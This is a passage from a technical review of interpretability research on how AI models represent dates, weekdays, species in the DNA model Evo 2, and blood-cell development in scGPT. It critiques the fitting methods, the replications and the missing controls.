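x_i is the activation for value i, and the matrix W reduces it to a few coordinates, z_i. Subtracting b sets the centre from which the method measures angles. cos(z_i, z_j) is the cosine similarity of two sets of coordinates, so its arccosine is the angle between them. Multiplying that angle by β gives a predicted distance in the ruler's units. For example, β is 58 days per radian if the dates lie on a perfect circle. The first term of the loss sums the squared differences between the predicted distances and the real distances d_ij.

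The second term penalises leaving too much of the activation outside the chosen subspace. The pseudoinverse W⁺ maps z_i back into the full space, which gives the part of x_i that lies within the subspace. The rest of x_i, including the ripples, lies outside it. Without this term, W could get the distances right using directions that hold almost none of the variance. Goodfire also needs W⁺ to calculate how much of the variance the subspace holds. A very large α would turn the method into ordinary PCA, but Goodfire found that a small value was enough and that the results weren't very sensitive to it.

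For the rippled circle, W can keep just the first two coordinates. Every distance around the circle is then exact, and the only remaining error is the ripple, which accounts for 4% of the variance.

The method can also make a shape look more regular than it is, because W can stretch some directions more than others before the angles are measured. If the dates lay on an ellipse three times as long as it was wide, W could stretch the short axis until the ellipse became a circle. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, even though distances in the original activations would still be distorted. The subspace's share of the variance comes from the unstretched activations, but the match with the ruler comes from the stretched ones. A researcher could check how much the stretching matters by measuring distances in the same subspace without it.

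Goodfire compares its approach to the structural probe that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning developed in 2019 to find grammar in language models. Their probe learns a linear map in which the squared distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. Goodfire's method uses angles instead of squared distances and adds the reconstruction term. Squared distances would suit a tree whose branches point in orthogonal directions, as in the four-species example, so using angles is a further assumption.

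A good fit to the training data is weak evidence, because a linear map from a space of 3,072 dimensions can generally send 365 points to any positions. W could therefore reproduce a calendar even if the dates were shuffled. The reconstruction term discourages such fits, but only weakly when α is small, so researchers have to test W on values that weren't used to train it.

Which values they leave out also matters. If 14 March is missing but 13 and 15 March are in the training data, W can do well just because neighbouring dates have similar activations. Leaving out all of March is a harder test, because W has to place those dates without any training examples from that month. For the same reason, Goodfire leaves out whole branches of the evolutionary tree.

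### Probes that trace the whole curve

Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) introduced linear field probing in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*. The method gives each point of a line, a circle or some other space its own position in activation space, whereas an ordinary probe estimates a single number, such as the year. The paper also proves the link between a manifold's shape and what linear readouts can compute.

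Researchers can choose a set of values for the feature and train one linear probe for each. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) does this for a language model whose predictions for the next number form a bell curve. At every layer, it trains probes to recognise nine centres for the curve, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The LessWrong post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* lists the properties such a family of probes should have. The probes should separate their values well at all layers, and their directions should change smoothly with the value. Blending two neighbouring probes should work for the values between them, and each probe should transfer only to nearby values. The check on intermediate values is particularly useful because it tests whether the curve continues between the points used to fit it.

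Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, avoids dividing the feature into separate values. "Superposition" means that the activation is a sum of many features' contributions, so the curve for one feature lies hidden among the others. His Manifold Probe looks for functions of the feature that a linear readout can predict well. For a value z and an activation x, it finds a smooth function f and a readout w that minimise

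$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - c\big)^2$$

together with penalties on large weights and on sharp bends in f. The constant c adjusts for the average. The function must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, because otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. Each further function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A second regression then finds the direction in activation space that goes with each function, and adding up the directions, each multiplied by its function, gives the curve.

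Modell applied the probe to layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and kept half of them for testing. At every layer, the function that the model represented most accurately was very close to the release year. This is consistent with a simple main part, although the probe ranks functions by how well a readout predicts them, not by how much variance they account for. For 17,381 places in the United States, the best function was more predictable than latitude or longitude, so a method that looked only for map coordinates would have missed it.

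The functions after the first one bend more and look like ripples. Modell also rotated the top five functions for release dates so that each was close to zero over as much of the range as possible, and the rotated functions roughly picked out decades. The same five dimensions can therefore be described as ripples or as decade detectors. The rotated functions had test R² values from 0.34 to 0.44, so the model represents this information only approximately.

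The Manifold Probe assumes that the feature is independent of everything else in the activation. Release dates don't satisfy this, since a song from 1955 differs from one from 2015 in its style and in the kind of artist who recorded it. Part of the fitted curve might represent those differences instead of time. The probe also needs perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models. Modell suggests reducing the dimensions with PCA first if there are fewer, but this could remove the ripples.

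### Shortcuts through the graph

A single wrong link can make the geodesic test fail badly. Suppose noise puts 1 April almost on top of 1 October, so that the two are linked. The shortest route from 15 March to 15 September should be 181 days long, but it can now go forward to 1 April, across the link to 1 October and back to 15 September, for a total of 33 days. The same link also shortens the routes between many other spring and autumn dates.

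A larger K makes shortcuts more likely, while a smaller K can break the graph into pieces. Modell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often have to remove bad links by hand to get reasonable distances. This is risky because someone who knows the calendar can identify bad links by checking which ones contradict it, and removing those links automatically improves the correlation. It would be safer to set a rule in advance, such as a maximum link length, and to report results for a range of K.

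### Waves that PCA produces from any smooth data

PCA tends to produce waves when data change gradually along some ordering, even when nothing in the data oscillates. In 2008, Persi Diaconis, Sharad Goel and Susan Holmes analysed the arches, or "horseshoes", that a related method produces, and in 2023 Maxwell Shinn wrote about "phantom oscillations" in PCA.

A random walk can misleadingly look like one dominant direction with smaller curved deviations when its principal components are plotted. Consider a walk of several hundred equal-length steps in a high-dimensional space, with each step orthogonal to all the others. Although the steps are not generated from waves, the first principal component of the positions is half a cosine wave and explains 61% of the variance. The second is a full wave and explains 15%, and the third is one and a half waves and explains 7%. The walk would also pass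 the geodesic test almost perfectly, because each position's nearest neighbours are the ones just before and after it, and all the steps are the same length.

The bends in such a plot are real, since PCA only rotates the points and doesn't change the distances between them. But it would be a mistake to treat each wave as something separate that the model has learned, because similarity that depends only on the distance between two values is enough to produce the waves, as Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts.

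Shuffling the labels is a common control, but it doesn't help here because destroying the order of the dates would also remove the waves from the random walk. A better control is artificial data in which similarity falls with distance exactly as in the model, but nothing else distinguishes one date from another. Only deviations beyond those in the artificial data need further explanation.

If no date on the circle is special, each frequency comes as a sine and a cosine with equal variance, so the ripple has no preferred starting point. The rippled circle instead has a cos 3t with no matching sin 3t, so its ripple peaks on three particular dates. A researcher who found such a ripple could ask what happens on those dates. To rule out noise, they could also check that the peaks stay in the same places with a different set of prompts.

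### Curves drawn through empty space

A curve fitted to the weekdays is almost entirely guesswork, because only seven points support it. Engels and colleagues noticed that their circles had no points between neighbouring weekdays. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and the activations moved towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

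Gupta and colleagues reproduced this effect in Llama-3.1-8B but found it was small. When they combined 22 clock times with the seven weekdays, the time of day shifted activations around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The model represented the time of day, but 99.8% of that variation was outside the plane of the circle.

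Gupta and colleagues also tried prompts that were uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activations stayed close to the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. If the space between two days represented uncertainty, the activations should have fallen there. The researchers conclude that the weekdays are better understood as seven separate states than as a continuous ring.

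They caution that weekdays are discrete, so colours and other continuous features may behave differently. Dates are also a safer case for the geodesic test because neighbouring dates are much closer together.

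## Measurement in a genome model: the tree of life in Evo 2

Species are a harder test of the flat-plus-curved claim than dates, because an evolutionary tree has thousands of branches and no single order. Goodfire found that distances between bacterial species in Evo 2's activations closely follow evolutionary distance, but an independent attempt to reproduce this found much weaker correlations. The distances in Evo 2 may also reflect the general make-up of a genome, which related species tend to share, instead of ancestry.

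### Why a DNA model would represent species

Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence (A, C, G or T) from the letters before it. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes two versions: one with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion letters, and one with 40 billion, trained on 9.3 trillion. Both can take up to a million letters as input. Several Goodfire researchers co-authored the paper.

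Knowing the organism helps with this prediction. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, called codons, and a stop codon marks the end of a protein. TGA is a stop codon in most species, but not in mycoplasmas, a group of very small bacteria. In some ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, it is the only stop codon. Brixi and colleagues inserted stop codons too early in genes from different species and measured how much this lowered the probability Evo 2 assigned to the sequence. The results matched all three genetic codes. For ciliates, the model needed between 4,000 and 8,000 letters of surrounding DNA to apply the right code.

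Evo 2's predictions therefore depend on some information about the organism, which the model may need thousands of letters to infer. But recognising a genetic code doesn't require a detailed family tree, so Goodfire tested whether the activations also reflect how closely species are related.

### From random DNA to one point per species

Comparing the same genes across species, as biologists usually do to infer an evolutionary tree, would be a poor way to test whether Evo 2 represents how species are related. Related species have nearly identical copies of many genes, and nearly identical inputs produce similar activations even if the model represents nothing about species.

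Goodfire avoided this by randomly sampling 4,000-letter regions from each species separately until they covered about 5% of its genome. For a genome of four million letters, that is about 50 regions. Two related species would then mostly contribute different genes.

The researchers took activations from layer 24 of 32, where probes had best predicted a species' taxonomic group. They kept only the last 2,000 positions of each region, so that the model had at least 2,000 letters of context at every position. They averaged over positions and regions to get one point per species. Averaging mostly cancels out the effects of the particular genes sampled but keeps anything present throughout the genome.

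### Distances in the original space and the subspace

Cosine similarity between species fell mostly steadily as the branch length between them increased. Goodfire then measured geodesic distances through a nearest-neighbour graph, as Modell and colleagues had done for dates. The graph became connected only when each species was linked to its 27 nearest neighbours, compared with 10 for the graph of years. When each species was linked to only 26, at least one group of 27 or more species must still have had no links to the rest.

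Geodesic distance rose in proportion to branch length except at the largest distances, nearly all of which involved the order Mycoplasmatales. Its members have no cell walls and greatly reduced genomes. Goodfire suggests that the graph didn't capture this outlying group well. Another possible explanation is that Evo 2 places species by the make-up of their DNA, so an order with unusual DNA wouldn't necessarily end up where its branch length implies.

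To look for a flat part, Goodfire learned a linear subspace in which angles match branch lengths. Using more than about ten dimensions improved accuracy little. With ten, the correlation between predicted and actual distances was 0.98, and the subspace accounted for about 70% of the variance among the species averages.

The researchers measured the 0.98 correlation on the same species they used to fit the subspace. The correlation was about as high for species left out at random, but those species still had close relatives in the training data. For a harder test, the researchers left out about 20 clades at a time (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants), each containing about 1% of the species. The correlation for those clades was about 0.9.

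The drop in correlation from 0.98 to 0.9 is larger than it looks, because the unexplained variation in distances rises from 4% to 19%. The subspace still clearly generalises to groups it wasn't fitted to. But a held-out clade of about 24 species probably has relatives in the training data, so leaving out whole phyla, which are much larger groups, would be a more demanding test.

Goodfire suspects that each clade has its own direction in the activations. The fitting procedure can learn to ignore that direction only if its training data include the clade.

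### An independent reproduction

In October 2025, a team that included Jake Yukich tried to reproduce the study in four and a half days on one graphics processor, as part of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety research. They published their write-up, *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), about five months later. They used 2,458 bacterial species and the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Goodfire hadn't specified the version, so the team inferred it from the number of layers.

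| Comparison with branch length | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance (Spearman) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Geodesic distance (Pearson) | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Ten-dimensional subspace, training species (Pearson) | 0.98 | 0.504 |
| Ten-dimensional subspace, clades left out | About 0.9 | Not tested |

The team concluded that they had reproduced the finding qualitatively. All three correlations were positive, and the learned subspace separated the main bacterial classes more clearly than the original activations did. But the correlation on the training species was only 0.504, well below 0.98.

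One explanation that *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* gives for the gap between 0.504 and 0.98 is wrong. The paper describes 0.98 as a result for clades left out of training, and therefore not directly comparable with 0.504. But Goodfire reports about 0.9 for those clades and 0.98 for the training species, so 0.504 and 0.98 are the right figures to compare. The explanation wouldn't account for the gap even if 0.98 were for the left-out clades, because fits to training data usually look better than fits to new data.

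The team also suspected that the nearest-neighbour graph could be unreliable where species are sparse. That might explain some of the geodesic gap, but the largest gap is in cosine distance, which doesn't use the graph or the learned subspace. So most of the problem must come from the choice of species, the averages or the matching of species to the tree.

The choice of species is a plausible cause. The team took its species from three chunks of Evo 2's training data, which may over-represent some lineages. Goodfire doesn't say how it chose its own. Correlations also depend on the spread of distances. If most pairs of species are about equally far apart, even accurate measurements will correlate less strongly with branch length.

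The number of regions may matter more. The write-up gives five samples per genome, or 20,000 letters, which is 0.5% of a genome of four million letters. If five is right, the averages would have about ten times as much sampling variance as Goodfire's. But the write-up also says that the samples covered about 5% of each genome, so it isn't clear how much DNA the team used.

The low correlation for the subspace (0.504) probably also reflects incomplete fitting. As with the 365 dates, there are fewer species than coordinates (2,458 against 4,096), so a linear map can fit almost any arrangement. If some arrangement in ten dimensions matches the tree well, as Goodfire's result suggests, a complete fit should find it even in noisy data. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence against a flat part. The linear map's flexibility also makes Goodfire's 0.98 weak evidence for a flat part, and the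 0.9 for clades left out of the fit is much stronger evidence.

The team also noted that Evo 2's later training data include taxonomic labels, inserted into the DNA every 131,000 letters and starting with the domain and phylum. The model therefore didn't have to learn every group from DNA alone. The labels could have led it to represent the groups separately, although they don't include branch lengths.

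### What a fitted subspace can show

Critics of the study have argued that a subspace like this is easy to find in any representation that gives similar genomes similar vectors. Suppose genomes changed only by swapping single letters, and someone encoded each genome as the list of its letters. Distances between these lists would follow evolutionary distance well, even though the encoding wouldn't contain any concept of a species. Even a random projection of the lists onto fewer dimensions would roughly preserve the distances.

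A random projection is unlikely to explain Goodfire's result, though. In ten random dimensions, squared distances typically have errors of about 45%, which would normally rule out a correlation of 0.98. Ten random dimensions out of 4,096 would also capture only about 0.2% of the variance on average, while Goodfire's subspace captures about 70%. Together with the result for held-out clades, this is good evidence that the subspace is a large and regular part of the species averages.

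The 70% is partly a result of averaging, which removes most of the variation between regions of the same genome and makes differences between species dominate. The subspace would probably hold a smaller share of the variance for single stretches of DNA, which are what Evo 2 processes. It would also help to know the share held by the top ten principal components, which is the most any ten dimensions can hold. If that share were 75%, the subspace would be close to the dominant structure in the data, but if it were 95%, the subspace would miss a good deal of that structure.

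These replies do not refute the critics' main point that a subspace can be large and regular even if the model doesn't use evolutionary relationships to make predictions. A model that only tracked each genome's preferred codons might produce the same subspace, because related species tend to prefer the same codons.

### Branch length as a ruler

If every branch of a phylogeny has a positive length, the distances between all pairs of species determine the whole tree, including its branching order. In principle, this answers another objection, that pairwise distances summarize a phylogeny poorly because biologists use its branching order as well as its branch lengths.

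Summarising all those distances with one correlation loses information. The 2,400 species form about 2.9 million pairs. If the species were divided into 100 clades of 24, only about 1% of the pairs would be within a clade, so the correlation would provide almost no information about recent branches. In the earlier four-species example, the first principal component alone has a correlation of exactly 1 with branch length, even though it places sibling species at the same point.

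A stricter test is to build a tree from the model's distances and compare its branching order with that of a published tree. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this for Evo 2 7B and several protein models in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, using more than 11,000 published trees. They scored each tree by the share of its splits that disagreed with the published one, from 0 (same branching order) to 1 (no splits in common).

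| Method | TreeBase | TreeFam |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Counting differences between sequences | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Phyla, a small model trained on evolutionary distances | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Standard alignment and tree-building software | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Evo 2 did worse than counting the positions at which two sequences differ. Ektefaie and colleagues also clustered bacterial sequences from the Genome Taxonomy Database, the source of Goodfire's tree. Evo 2's clusters matched the known groups worse than those of any other model they tested, at every level from class to species.

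These results don't directly contradict Goodfire's. Ektefaie and colleagues built their trees from sequences of individual proteins, without averaging over a genome, and used straight-line distances instead of a fitted subspace. Their results show that raw distances between individual sequences in Evo 2 don't give a good branching order, but the ten-dimensional subspace could still contain one. Researchers could check by building trees for the clades left out of training and comparing them with the reference tree. Reporting the correlation separately for close and distant relatives would also help.

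### The other 30% of the variance

Goodfire counts the ten-dimensional subspace as further evidence that feature manifolds consist of a flat part with ripples. The subspace supports the flat part, at least for species averages, but the study doesn't show that the other 30% of the variance consists of ripples.

Some of the 30% could be regular curvature that helps the model separate neighbouring species. Some could be the clade-specific directions that Goodfire proposed to explain the weaker results for clades left out. These directions would be parts of the tree that didn't fit into ten dimensions, rather than ripples along a curve. Some could reflect traits that unrelated bacteria share because they live in similar places. Some must also be sampling noise, since each average covers only about 5% of a genome.

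Researchers could measure the noise by splitting each species' regions into two halves and averaging each half separately. Any difference between the two averages isn't a stable property of the species. Researchers could then check whether what is stable predicts a trait such as oxygen use beyond what the tree's recent branches explain.

The study also has little direct evidence of curvature. If the manifold were strongly curved, geodesic distance should match branch length clearly better than cosine distance does. In the figures above, it doesn't match any better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.80, although the comparison is rough because one is a Pearson correlation and the other a Spearman correlation.

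It is also somewhat uncertain how flat the flat part is, because the 0.98 describes distances after the learned map may have stretched them, rather than distances in the model's own space.

### Ancestry or genomic style

Sampling random regions avoids comparing copies of the same gene, but it doesn't control for genome-wide properties such as GC content (the share of letters that are G or C), codon preferences, and the frequencies of short combinations of letters. Close relatives tend to be similar in all of these.

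Goodfire calls these patterns a genome's "style" and compares them to an author's choice of words. Evo 2 might infer the species from the style of the DNA it has processed so far, or it might recognise memorised sequences that are unique to one group. Software for identifying microbes often relies on such unique sequences.

The preliminary evidence favours style. Goodfire trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict each species' position in the ten-dimensional subspace from the genome-wide frequencies of just 340 sequences, all those of up to four letters. The predictions correlated with the real positions at about 0.9. The subspace's first principal component also correlated with the frequencies of certain codons.

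Two distantly related bacteria could have similar styles, because codon preferences are related to how quickly a species grows and GC content may reflect biases in how cells repair DNA. If Evo 2 mainly represents style, its geometry would match the tree only to the extent that style does.

In *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, Raju (2026) argues that Evo 2's activations work like counts of short sequences. The preprint tests whether the model treats a sequence the same way as its reverse complement, which is the same DNA read from the opposite strand. For each set of sequences, Raju compared the pattern of similarities between them before and after replacing every sequence with its reverse complement. The two patterns correlated at 0.88 for real human DNA but only 0.14 for random DNA.

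Raju then shuffled each real sequence while keeping its exact count of each two-letter combination. The shuffled sequences recovered 97% of the difference between random and real DNA, while artificial sequences that matched only the average frequencies across the whole set recovered 3%. The pattern of similarities therefore depends mostly on the composition of each individual sequence. The activations may also contain other information, since this test measures only one kind of similarity.

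In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) found evidence on both sides using a smaller, one-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They compared its activations with simple counts of six-letter sequences on 57 classification tasks, such as recognising the regions that switch genes on. The counts did better on 52, and adding Evo 2's activations to them usually made the results worse.

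Yet the activations aren't simply a linear function of the counts. A linear regression from the six-letter frequencies to the activations had a median R² of only 0.17 for Evo 2, the lowest of the five models tested. The unexplained variance could come from the order of the letters, but Civale and colleagues point out that it could also be noise or a nonlinear function of composition.

Their 0.17 and Goodfire's 0.9 may be compatible. Civale and colleagues used final-layer activations for individual sequences and weighted every coordinate equally. Goodfire averaged over many regions, then used a method that can fit nonlinear relationships to predict ten dimensions that hold most of the variance. Composition could explain most of the variation in those ten dimensions but little in the thousands of others.

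Whether training adds anything beyond composition may also depend on the model. *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome* (Wu, 2026) introduces GenomeOcean, a model trained on DNA from environments such as oceans, lakes and soil. Wu grouped DNA fragments from ten microbial species by their activations and scored how well the groups matched the real species, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance.

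| Source of the vectors | Match with real species |
|---|---|
| GenomeOcean, trained | 0.86 |
| Frequencies of four-letter combinations | 0.79 |
| Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2 | 0.68 |
| GenomeOcean, untrained | 0.31 |

Training clearly helped GenomeOcean, but the model did only slightly better than simple frequencies, and Evo did worse than them. Wu also found that a linear map closely relates GenomeOcean's activations to Evo 2's, and took this as evidence of a shared genomic manifold. But two models that both track composition would probably match in the same way.

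*LAMBDA*, a benchmark that includes finding viral DNA inside bacterial genomes, offers some evidence that DNA models learn more than simple statistics. Untrained DNA models had done as well as trained ones in some earlier studies, which *LAMBDA* attributes to the tasks being too easy. Evo 2 found the viral sequences more accurately than the other DNA models, but less accurately than the best specialised software.

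The most useful comparison would be to fit the same ten-dimensional subspace to the 340 short-sequence frequencies alone, without Evo 2. If held-out clades again gave a correlation of about 0.9, the model's geometry would add little to those frequencies. If the correlation were much lower, Evo 2 would have learned something about ancestry that these frequencies don't capture. An untrained copy of Evo 2 would show how much of the geometry comes from training. No one appears to have published either comparison, or the same measurements for layers other than 24.

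## Measurement in single-cell and other scientific models

Researchers can study how much of a model's geometry is already present in its input more easily with single-cell models than with Evo 2, because each cell's input is a list of numbers that gives it a position and a distance from every other cell. In one such model, a compact, mostly flat map reflects how blood cells develop, but much of that flatness could come from the data or the fitting method.

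### Blood-cell development in scGPT

scGPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that researchers trained on gene expression in individual cells. A cell's gene expression is a list with one number per gene, measuring how active that gene is. Kendiukhov took Goodfire's study as a precedent and looked in scGPT for a map of hematopoiesis, the process in which stem cells develop into red blood cells, T cells, monocytes and other blood cells.

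He measures the distance between two cell types by counting the steps between them on a chart of developmental stages. This is cruder than branch length on an evolutionary tree because every step counts the same, however much the cell changes. He acknowledges that no true measure of developmental distance exists.

Single-cell measurements are noisy, so Kendiukhov averaged over all cells with the same donor, tissue and cell type, and called each average an "anchor". His first panel had 298 anchors from Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of human cells. He used the loss function described earlier to learn ten coordinates for each anchor, so that the angles between anchors matched their developmental distances. He built a second panel of 616 anchors from 564,253 cells that weren't in the first panel. These cells came from 21 donors and 27 tissues and covered 34 stages.

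The last three columns below give the correlation between predicted and actual developmental distances for anchors left out of the fit.

| Panel | Trustworthiness | Random anchors left out | Donors left out | Branches left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 0.979 | 0.495 | 0.496 | 0.382 |
| Second panel (616 anchors) | 0.985 | 0.594 | 0.596 | 0.453 |
| Lung | 0.617 | 0.236 | 0.687 | 0.058 |

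Trustworthiness measures whether neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the original data. A panel needed a trustworthiness of at least 0.80 and correlations of at least 0.20 to pass. Kendiukhov set these thresholds beforehand.

The second panel passed every test, but its correlation of 0.453 for left-out branches is far below the 0.9 that Goodfire found for left-out clades in Evo 2. The two results use different rulers and types of correlation, so the comparison is rough.

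The number of cells also makes the validation look larger than it is. The 616 anchors form 189,420 pairs, but 34 stages give only 561 pairs of different stages, each with a single developmental distance. When Kendiukhov left out random anchors, the training data usually still contained others from the same stage. Both panels come from the same atlas, and excluding the first panel's cells doesn't exclude its donors. In a more independent test, he applied the first panel's map, without refitting it, to 165 anchors from a separate set of seven cohorts and got a correlation of 0.50.

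The lung panel shows that a high correlation for new donors doesn't mean the map will work for new branches. Its correlation for left-out donors, 0.687, is the highest in the table, yet the map was almost useless for a branch missing from the training data. The panel was small, and lung tissue probably contains few early blood cells, so this failure doesn't rule out a developmental map in scGPT.

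The map also recovers the order of stages better in some branches than in others. Its correlation with the known order was 0.77 for red blood cells and 0.57 for granulocytes (a group of white blood cells), but only 0.08 for monocytes maturing into macrophages.

### What the flatness test measured

Kendiukhov tested directly for Goodfire's pattern of a flat part with ripples. In a three-dimensional projection of the 616 anchors, the best-fitting plane explained 99.25% of the variance. After he removed any smooth quadratic bend from the deviations, the best-fitting wave explained 17% of the remaining variance (R² = 0.171, p = 0.0033). In the full ten dimensions, the first two principal components explained 89.3% of the variance in the first panel and 78.4% in the second.

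The 99.25% is weaker evidence of flatness than it seems, because the projection had already removed most of the dimensions in which anchors could deviate from the plane. Even a perfectly round three-dimensional cloud has 67% of its variance in a plane.

The 99.25% is also hard to reconcile with the 78.4%. If the first two components account for 78.4% of the variance, the other eight account for 21.6%, an average of 2.7% each. The third component is the largest of those eight, so it must account for at least 2.7%. A plane could then capture at most about 97% of the variance in the first three components. The 99.25% must therefore come from a different projection or from a different weighting of the anchors.

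The 78.4% is more informative, but it isn't comparable to Goodfire's 70% for Evo 2, because it is a share of ten fitted coordinates and the 70% was a share of the variance in the activations.

The flatness could also be a result of fitting the coordinates to distances on the chart of blood development. In the earlier four-species example, the oldest split alone accounted for 71% of the variance. If the chart also has a few dominant splits, any coordinates that match its distances will have a few dominant dimensions, whatever model they come from. Researchers could check this by arranging the 34 stages using only the chart's distances, without any cell data, and measuring how much of the variance two dimensions account for.

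The waves are tiny. Only 0.75% of the variance in the three-dimensional projection lies outside the plane, and the best wave explains at most 17% of that, or about 0.13% of the total. The p-value of 0.0033 matches a test with 300 random shuffles in which none did as well as the real data.

In the full ten dimensions, Kendiukhov found significant waves in all eight remaining dimensions in the first panel and in five of eight in the second. As a control, he generated a random cloud of points with the same mean and covariance as the second panel, and it had no significant waves. This rules out some false positives, but the random cloud has no clusters, whereas the real anchors cluster by stage. A wave that fits 34 clusters will automatically fit most of the 616 anchors. A fairer control would scatter artificial anchors around 34 random centres.

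It is also unclear whether the waves have any biological meaning. Kendiukhov tested five associations between the wavy dimensions and the activity of genes involved in red blood cell development, and none was significant after he corrected for multiple tests.

Some of the smaller dimensions do contain biological information, though. The map separated CD4 and CD8 T cells, two closely related types of immune cell, with an AUROC of 0.646 in the default three-dimensional view and 0.822 in all ten dimensions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Keeping only the plane would therefore lose a real distinction. But these two cell types separate late in development, so the extra dimensions probably hold recent branches of the tree, like the split between siblings in the four-species example, and aren't necessarily ripples.

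### What scGPT contributes to the map

The map may owe little to scGPT's computation. To make it, Kendiukhov exported matrices of weights from the trained model and averaged them over its early, middle and late layers. For a cell with expression values x for 1,200 genes, the first stage calculates

$$f(x) = \big[\,x(A_{\text{early}} - A_{\text{mid}})\;;\; x(A_{\text{mid}} - A_{\text{late}})\,\big]$$

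This gives 2,400 numbers. The second stage uses a learned matrix to reduce these to ten coordinates. He describes the exported weights as value-projection matrices. Such matrices normally transform the embedding of one gene at a time, but his have a row and a column for every gene, so it isn't clear exactly how they relate to scGPT's own calculations.

Both stages are linear, so they combine into a single matrix that turns 1,200 expression values into ten coordinates. The method seems to skip the nonlinear steps that make scGPT a deep network. Kendiukhov describes the anchors as averages of scGPT's embeddings, but his timings suggest that the version he benchmarked never runs the model. Preparing that version took about 100 seconds, while passing the cells through scGPT took 5,164 seconds.

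If so, a linear map could compute the ten coordinates directly from gene expression. The weights from scGPT can still influence which map the fitting procedure finds, and this could matter a lot because 298 anchors are too few to determine a unique map from 1,200 genes. But the result would then be about a useful set of weights, and only indirectly about the shape of scGPT's activations.

Fitting the same ten coordinates directly to raw expression, and replacing scGPT's matrices with random ones of the same size, would show how useful the weights are. Kendiukhov reports neither control, although both should take only minutes. If random matrices worked as well, the map would depend on the expression data and the developmental chart, and not on what scGPT learned.

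His benchmark is the closest substitute. It tests pseudotime, an estimate of how far each cell has progressed through development. Each method ordered cells from donors it hadn't trained on, and the score was the correlation between this order and the stages on the chart. The direction of a pseudotime ordering is arbitrary, so the main score ignores the correlation's sign.

| Method | Correlation, ignoring sign | Tests with the right direction |
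|---|---|---|
| scGPT map, trained on individual cells | 0.439 | 71% |
| Palantir, an established pseudotime method | 0.331 | 47% |
| Raw expression | 0.266 | 38% |
| First ten principal components of expression | 0.259 | 38% |
| scGPT map, trained on anchors | 0.235 | 65% |

The cell-trained map beat Palantir, the best of the established methods, by a clear margin across 88 splits of the data. But it was trained on 6,925 cells labelled with their developmental stages, and those stages come from the same chart that determines the score. Palantir and principal component analysis don't use stage labels, so the advantage could come from the labels rather than from scGPT.

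The anchor-trained map, which is closer to the manifold Kendiukhov originally found, had the lowest score of all ten methods, although it got the direction right more often than any established method. Because the score ignores the sign, chance correlations also raise it somewhat for every method, so scores of around 0.26 may not mean much. The 88 splits reuse only 15 test donors, so they are far from independent.

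Other results suggest that the exported weights might help with some tasks. Kendiukhov compared small neural networks trained directly on raw expression with a network that used the ten coordinates. The raw-expression networks identified developmental stages more accurately (about 0.50 compared with 0.47, weighting every stage equally), but the network that used the coordinates was better at separating CD4 from CD8 T cells (AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.83). However, the map's training on labelled cells could explain this advantage too.

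For a second map, of how cells signal to one another, Kendiukhov did compare the result with a simple baseline. On new data, the final version's distances correlated with the ruler at 0.983, while two ordinary principal components reached about 0.977. This baseline had clearly beaten the first version, by about 0.98 to 0.91. The final version gained its lead of 0.006 only after a series of revisions, each of which he checked against the same external data. The high correlation is therefore weak evidence that scGPT had organised the information in any special way.

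### A search through 141 hypotheses

In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) searched much more widely than the blood-cell study, which examined one kind of geometry in depth. A language-model agent proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about scGPT and Geneformer, another single-cell model. In this study, each point is a gene, placed by its activations averaged over many cells. The agent mostly tested whether the geometry helps predict which genes regulate each other.

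About 70 hypotheses clearly failed and 30 were inconclusive. The other 40 gave results in the expected direction, of which roughly 27 passed their main control. Fewer than 15 passed the strictest control, which required a result to beat every type of randomised data at once.

The tests most relevant to curvature gave mixed results. Gains in the table are increases in AUROC over simpler measures.

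| Test | Initial result | Result with stricter controls |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion distance, based on random walks between neighbouring genes | Gain of 0.017 | Gain of 0.008, no longer significant in two of three tissue datasets |
| Forman curvature, calculated from the links between neighbours | AUROC of 0.34 to 0.39, below chance | Failed at the first stage |
| Bridge curvature | Gain of 0.079, positive in all 24 runs | Failed in all six groups of tests |
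| Triangle defect | Gain of 0.026 | Passed in all six groups |
| Loops among neighbouring genes | Significant in at least 11 of 12 layers | Not significant in any of 24 tests |

The diffusion result weakened when Kendiukhov compared only pairs of genes with similar coexpression, which is how closely their activity rises and falls together. Some of the apparent value of distances along the manifold therefore came from coexpression already present in the expression data.

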